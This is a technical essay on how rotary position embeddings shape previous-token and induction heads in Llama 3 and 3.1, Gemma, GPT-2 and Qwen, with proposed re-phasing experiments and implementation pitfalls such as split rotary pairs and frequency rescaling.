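Barbero and colleagues repeated their measurements on Llama 3.1 8B and got much the same results as in Gemma. In the layer averages, the slow pairs have the longest queries and keys, while the value vectors show no such pattern. They also plotted the queries of four heads in the last layer. One of these, a diagonal head, has much longer fast pairs than the other three. It is the third head of the fourth group, which would be L31H14 counting layers and heads from zero. The paper shows no previous-token head in Llama.

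The paper gives the starting frequency of the long slow pairs as $500{,}000^{-40/64}$, which it rounds to 0.0001 radians per token. The correct value is about 0.00027, the frequency of pair 41. In Gemma these pairs start at about 0.0006, so the correction brings the two models closer together and supports the paper's claim that the bands start at similar frequencies.

However, the formula leaves out Llama 3.1's rescaling, which slows pair 41 by a further factor of eight, to about 0.000034. The band therefore starts at a frequency about 18 times lower in the released model than in Gemma. The models are closer relative to their context lengths, since the first pair of the band turns 5.2 radians over Gemma's 8,192 tokens and 4.5 radians over Llama 3.1's 131,072.

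### What frequency use can establish

Knowing which rotary pairs a head uses can help a researcher shortlist positional heads, work out which pairs produce a head's attention pattern, and choose which pairs to change in a causal test.

The shortlist is probably the least valuable of these, because attention is easy to measure. Running a few prompts through the model gives each head's average attention to the previous token. A shortlist based only on the model's weights avoids running the model, but it is rough. For each head, *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* combines the query and key matrices into one matrix and uses its eigenvalues to estimate how much it rotates vectors instead of stretching them. In Llama 3 8B, the median of the five strongest previous-token heads is at the 79th percentile on this measure. A shortlist would need about 215 of the 1,024 heads to include three of those five.

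The measure seems to reflect frequency use. Its correlation with previous-token attention in Llama is 0.33 after controlling for how much of the matrix is antisymmetric, and falls to zero after also controlling for the average frequency of the head's directional part. But all these quantities come from the same weights, so the result doesn't show that fast pairs cause the attention pattern.

For that, a researcher has to split the logits of a particular head by pair and then change some of the pairs.

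### One head, step by step

Head 26 of layer 14 in Llama 3 8B (L14H26) is a good example to work through. It is one of the model's strongest previous-token heads, and it lost 85% of its slash score when Cheng and colleagues left six fast pairs unrotated. A researcher working on Llama 3.1 should first check that L14H26 still attends to the previous token in that model.

The attention pattern comes first. The slash score is only an average, so it's worth recording the weights at individual positions as well.

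The next step is to split the logits by pair. For a query at position $i$ and a rival token at position $j$, pair $\ell$ favours the previous token by

$$\Delta_\ell = \big(q_i^{(\ell)}\big)^\top \rho(\omega_\ell)^{-1} k_{i-1}^{(\ell)} \;-\; \big(q_i^{(\ell)}\big)^\top \rho(\omega_\ell)^{\,j-i} k_j^{(\ell)}$$

Adding up the 64 values of $\Delta_\ell$ and dividing by $\sqrt{128}$ gives the previous token's lead in the logits. This should match the lead computed from the model's own logits. In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, a similar reconstruction agreed to about 0.000001 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.01 in the 16-bit format used for Llama. A larger mismatch probably means the code uses the wrong pairs or frequencies.

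Recomputing $\Delta_\ell$ without the rotations shows how much of the lead comes from the queries and keys themselves. A slow pair can give the previous token a higher score than its neighbours only if those tokens' keys differ. If slow pairs account for much of the lead, the head is probably matching content, or positional information that earlier layers have written into the vectors.

The third step is to repeat both measurements on random tokens. A prompt that repeats a single token is a stricter test, because it removes all differences in token identity. On such a prompt, a first-layer head without rotation would give each of the $i$ available tokens a weight of $1/i$. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* bases its measure of positional bias on the difference $\alpha_{i,j} - 1/i$.

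### Moving the peak instead of destroying it

The last step is to change chosen pairs in this head alone, such as by not rotating them. In the equal-amplitude example for Llama, where every pair has an amplitude of 4, leaving the eight fastest pairs unrotated lowers the previous token's weight from 99% to about 31%. Most of the rest goes to the current token and the tokens two and three places back.

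A wider, lower peak is what the mechanism predicts, but many kinds of damage could weaken a head. A more specific test is to re-phase the pairs so that their waves peak at another distance. Turning the query's arrow in pair $\ell$ back by $\omega_\ell$ changes the pair's contribution from

$$A_\ell \cos(\omega_\ell\, m + \varphi_\ell) \quad \text{to} \quad A_\ell \cos\big(\omega_\ell (m-1) + \varphi_\ell\big)$$

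which moves its wave one token further back. In the example, doing this to only the eight fastest pairs gives the token two places back a lead of $1.30A$ over the previous token and $1.52A$ over the token three places back. With $A = 4$, its weight is about 99%. The peak is almost as sharp as before, but in a different place. If L14H26 works like the example, its bright line should move down by one. A trained head will not behave so neatly, and it may take more or fewer pairs to move the line.

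Re-phasing should also cause a specific error in induction. Suppose the text is "A B C D" followed later by "A B". Normally a previous-token head writes "preceded by B" at C, and an induction head uses this to predict C. After the shift, the previous-token head would write "preceded by B" at D instead, so the model should skip C and predict D.

GPT-2 small makes this kind of error when its main previous-token head, L4H11, attends to the wrong place. When prompted to repeat "ninja turtle pirate", the model gives "turtle" a 99% probability after "ninja". Editing L4H11's attention so that "pirate" replaces "turtle" as the word after "ninja", and doubling the head's output, changes the probabilities to 65% for "pirate" and 26% for "turtle". Because this edit changes the attention weights directly, it tests what the head does for induction but not how it finds the previous token.

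### Measuring the effect on induction

The simplest measure of induction is the model's loss on the second copy of a repeated random sequence. It helps to check the induction heads as well. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 common tokens repeated twice, and scores each head by how much the second copy attends to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one:

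$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} \alpha_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

With $N = 1{,}000$, this score is the average weight on the token exactly 999 places back. A purely positional head with a line at that distance would score well without matching anything, and some Llama heads do have faint lines far from the diagonal. Repeating the measurement with another $N$ distinguishes the two kinds of head, because only an induction head's line moves with $N$.

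The model also has to be good at the task before the intervention. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tests induction on sequences of 256 tokens in which a random pair "A B" appears once before the final "A". Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE score only 4.05%, 1.00% and 4.80% before the intervention, which leaves little room to measure a decline. A sequence repeated in full is easier because it gives the model more evidence that it should copy.

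Xu's controls are more useful here. The study compares removing a set of heads with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers, and with removing every head in those layers. For L14H26, the first control would be to make the same change to the fast pairs of other layer-14 heads. Re-phasing the slow half of the pairs in L14H26 itself is a weaker control, because moving those waves by one token changes almost nothing, whatever the head uses them for.

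### What has been tested so far

Nobody seems to have published a test that changes chosen fast pairs in a single previous-token head and measures both the head's attention pattern and induction. Cheng and colleagues changed chosen pairs but measured only the attention pattern. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) keeps rotating pairs selected by frequency or length within each head and stops rotating the rest. It does this to make inference more efficient and fine-tunes the model afterwards, so the result cannot show what the original heads relied on.

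*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* comes closest. It changes one head at a time and measures induction, but it changes all the pairs together. Each pair's contribution has a cosine part and a sine part:

$$A_\ell \cos(\omega_\ell\, m + \varphi_\ell) = A_\ell \cos\varphi_\ell \cos(\omega_\ell\, m) \;-\; A_\ell \sin\varphi_\ell \sin(\omega_\ell\, m)$$

The cosine part is the same for a token $m$ places back as it would be for one $m$ places ahead. Only the sine part distinguishes the two directions, and the study removes it. In the Pythia head below, this flattened the peak at the previous token. The study tried every head in three models, and in each one the head with the largest effect on induction was among the two strongest previous-token heads:

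| Model | Head | Rank as previous-token head | Induction loss before | Induction loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | L5H2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | L1H11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | L14H26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

If the losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability Llama assigns to the right token falls from 74% to 40%. This is strong evidence that L14H26 needs rotation to contribute to induction, and it fits the drop in the head's slash score.

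Neither study shows that changing only the fast pairs harms induction. Another limitation is that Cheng and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B.

The equal-amplitude example suggests that it would. In that example, the sine part of pair $\ell$ contributes $A\sin^2\omega_\ell$ to the previous token's logit, and the eight fastest pairs supply 95% of the total. Removing the sine part from all 64 pairs therefore has nearly the same effect as removing it from those eight. Removing it from all 64 lowers the previous token's logit by $2.44A$ and leaves the current token's unchanged, so the current token moves ahead by $1.02A$ and the head becomes a diagonal head. In a trained head, however, slow pairs can have any phase, and their sine parts could matter more at long distances.

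### When changing one head does nothing

In the same study, the other heads that gave the previous token more than half of their attention had almost no effect on induction. One of these is Llama's strongest previous-token head, in layer 0. The paper describes this head as too early to feed induction, but that is doubtful because a layer 0 head's output remains available to later layers unless they overwrite it. The paper's other explanation, that several heads do the same job, seems more likely.

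Induction heads also seem to be partly redundant. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing one induction head from Llama 3.1 8B had little effect on the model's ability to recognise patterns, while removing more than three effectively disabled that ability.

The June 2026 study *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* shows that a null result from changing one head can be misleading. It examines retrieval heads, which copy a needed token from far back in the text. Setting 16 of 128 coordinates to zero in a single head never changed accuracy, because the model was already at 100% and other heads could compensate. But in Qwen2.5-14B, zeroing the slowest coordinates in 30% of the retrieval heads lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. The drop was 58.5 points with 50% of the heads and 97.5 points with all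 of them.

If re-phasing L14H26 moves its line but leaves induction intact, the sensible next step is to re-phase the other strong previous-token heads along with it. Loss is also a better measure than accuracy here, since it can rise before the model starts making mistakes.

### Pairs in two halves

Mishandling the pairs can produce convincing but wrong results, and it is easy to forget that common code pairs coordinate $j$ with coordinate $j + 64$. This pairing is more accurately a feature of the weights as converted for Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, although *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) describes it as a feature of the Llama 2 architecture. The conversion code in *Why llama weight in huggingface need to do permute on wq/wk*, a forum question, reorders the query and key matrices of Meta's original files, and a reply in *Is LLaMA rotary embedding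 implementation correct?* confirms that the Meta and Hugging Face checkpoints differ in this way.

Meta's version and the converted version of the model give the same logits as long as the rotation code matches the weights. But the eight fastest pairs are coordinates 0 to 15 in Meta's files, and coordinates 0 to 7 and 64 to 71 in the converted ones. A researcher who sets coordinates 0 to 15 to zero in the converted model removes one coordinate from each of the 16 fastest pairs.

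This does something worse than remove too little. If one coordinate of a pair survives after rotation, and the query's and key's arrows start at angles $a$ and $b$, the pair contributes

$$A\cos(\omega i + a)\cos(\omega j + b) = \tfrac{A}{2}\Big[\cos\big(\omega(i-j) + a - b\big) + \cos\big(\omega(i+j) + a + b\big)\Big]$$

The last term depends on the sum of the two positions, so the edit adds a dependence on absolute position that RoPE never had.

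A simple check for this mistake is to add the same number to every position index, which should leave a rotary model's logits unchanged. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports this test on pretrained models with shifts of 16, 64 and 256. In the rotary models, no logit in the first layer changed by more than 0.0006% of the largest one, which is rounding error. In models with absolute position encodings, the largest change was between 42% and 119% of the largest logit. If an edited Llama's logits change by more than rounding error, the edit has probably split a pair.

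### Four query heads, one key head

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key heads, so four query heads share each set of keys. L14H26 shares its keys with heads 24, 25 and 27, so changing those keys would change all four heads. Re-phasing avoids this because rotating the query alone is enough to move the peak. Unrotating a pair requires removing the rotation from both the query and the key, so the code has to recompute L14H26's logits with a separate copy of the keys.

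Shared keys also make plots of key length harder to interpret. A key head may have long fast pairs because only one of its four query heads uses them. In the last-layer group that Barbero and colleagues plotted, the queries show which head is the diagonal one.

Heads that share keys can still behave differently. In Llama 3.1, *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* found that groups of four with at least one retrieval head had 1.5 on average, and only 2.9% of these groups consisted entirely of retrieval heads.

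### Which wavelengths Llama 3.1 changes

The released configuration of Llama 3.1 8B confirms that the rescaling affects only long wavelengths. The boundaries at 2,048 and 8,192 tokens come from two limits in the file, 4 and 1, by which the model divides the original length. The pairs fall into these groups:

| Pairs | Original wavelengths (tokens) | Change in Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 29 | 6 to 1,960 | none |
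| 30 to 35 | 2,400 to 6,700 | slower by a factor between 1 and 8 |
| 36 to 64 | 8,200 to 2.6 million | 8 times slower |

Code that computes frequencies from the base alone is therefore right for a previous-token head's fast pairs but wrong for slow pairs at long distances. At 1,000 tokens, for example, pair 36 should turn by about 0.1 radians, but the uncorrected formula gives 0.76. Edited copies of the configuration are another risk. In *Update config.json*, Inna432 proposed deleting the two limits and the original length from one such file, which would leave only the factor of 8 and the name of the method.

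### Lengths after normalisation

Llama 3 and 3.1 don't normalize their queries and keys. Some newer models, including Qwen3, scale each head's query and key to a standard length and then multiply every coordinate by a learned weight. Before the learned weights are applied, the squared lengths of the pairs in each query or key add up to a fixed total, so if one pair gets longer, others must get shorter. A fast pair may therefore be short only because a slow pair is long.

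All the query heads in a Qwen3 layer also share the same learned normalization weights. If every head in a layer has long pairs in the same place, the pattern could come partly from those weights rather than from each head learning it separately. It is safer to compare Llama 3 and Qwen3 by each pair's effect on the logits than by its length.

### Long pairs are not always important

Even in Llama, a pair's length is a poor guide to how much a head depends on it. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* compared norm and frequency directly in OLMo-2 7B, which has the same base and number of pairs as Llama 3. It took 30 retrieval heads, set 16 of each head's 128 coordinates to zero, and tested whether the model could still find a passphrase in a text of 4,096 tokens:

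| Coordinates set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 16 slowest | 88.5% |
| 16 fastest | 100% |
| 16 with the largest norm | 100% |
| 16 with the smallest norm | 98.5% |
| 16 at random | 100% |

Patching the 32 slowest coordinates reduced accuracy to 17.5%, compared with 98% for 32 random ones. The study concludes that frequency, not norm, determines which coordinates retrieval depends on. The effect of frequency was in the same direction in all five models it tested, but its size depended heavily on how many heads the patch covered and how the study identified them.

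The result counts against using the norm of each row of query-matrix weights as a measure of importance. Barbero and colleagues instead measured the lengths of actual queries and keys. Row norms and these lengths can differ because a row of small weights can produce a large coordinate if its input always points the same way. In Qwen2.5, the row norm also leaves out the biases that the model adds to its queries. So the experiment does not show that the long pairs in Barbero and colleagues' plots are unimportant. It also ranks coordinates individually, which can split pairs.

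The study's suggested explanation for the frequency result, that slow coordinates carry the long-range positional signal retrieval needs, is also questionable. The 16 slowest coordinates in OLMo-2 are pairs 57 to 64, and even the fastest of these pairs turns by only 0.04 radians over 4,096 tokens, so their contributions hardly depend on distance. Setting them to zero removes whatever content they match, which is a simpler explanation for the loss of accuracy. Stopping only their rotation would distinguish the two explanations. If the simpler one is right, accuracy should not change.

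For a previous-token head, the order of importance should be reversed, with the fastest pairs mattering most. The unrotated bands in L14H26 support this for the attention pattern.

### Could Llama work like GPT-2?

A head can also attend to the previous token using information that earlier layers wrote into the token vectors. GPT-2 small seems to work this way. It adds a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions instead of using rotation. Averaging these vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring positions share the same vector, hardly changes the attention of its main previous-token heads. These heads therefore probably don't rely on matching each position's vector with the one before it.

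The heads rely on the causal mask instead. Some heads in the first layers spread their attention over all earlier tokens, so their output depends on how much text came before. Heads such as L2H2 use this information to give higher logits to more recent tokens. They also give a low logit to any token that resembles the current one. Since the mask excludes later tokens and the current token gets a low logit, the previous token gets the highest.

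L4H11 has a much sharper pattern and works differently. It seems to combine what the earlier previous-token heads have written. Preventing every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts L4H11's pattern at those positions. The head also does worse when the same token appears twice in a row, as a head that matches content would.

A Llama head in layer 14 could do the same. An earlier head could write "preceded by cat" at "sat", and the layer 14 head could match this information with the key of "cat". Testing with random tokens would not reveal this, because earlier heads would write the same kind of information about those tokens.

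The evidence from weights suggests that rotary models usually do something else. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* compared the strongest previous-token heads in seven models. In the three rotary models, the median head was between the 79th and 89th percentiles of its model on the rotation measure. In GPT-2, two other models with learned positions, and one that subtracts a distance penalty from the logits, it was between the 14th and 26th. The two ranges are far apart, but the evidence is only suggestive because it comes from seven models.

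The interventions provide more direct evidence. Without the fast rotations, L14H26 lost a larger share of its slash score than L0H2, even though L14H26 could use information from earlier heads and L0H2, a first-layer head, has none to use. Most of L14H26's pattern therefore depends on rotation within the head, although earlier heads may still contribute. L14H26's keys vary more than its queries, so they could carry information from those heads.

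Rotary models can learn previous-token attention in another way when training discourages the usual one. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* trained small two-layer models with a penalty that removed the sine part from every pair. Induction took about 1.4 times as long to appear but reached the same final level. The logits of the new previous-token heads were symmetric, with equal peaks one token back and one token ahead. The causal mask hid the peak ahead, much as it hides later tokens from GPT-2's heads.

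The best candidates for a GPT-2-like mechanism may be Gemma 7B's L13H3 and L19H13, which kept most of their slash scores when six fast pairs stopped rotating. Those measurements look unreliable, but re-phasing the two heads' fast pairs would still be worthwhile. If the heads rely on their own rotation, their attention should move to the token two places back. If they rely on positional information from earlier layers, their attention should stay on the previous token, and blocking attention to the previous token in those earlier layers should break the pattern.
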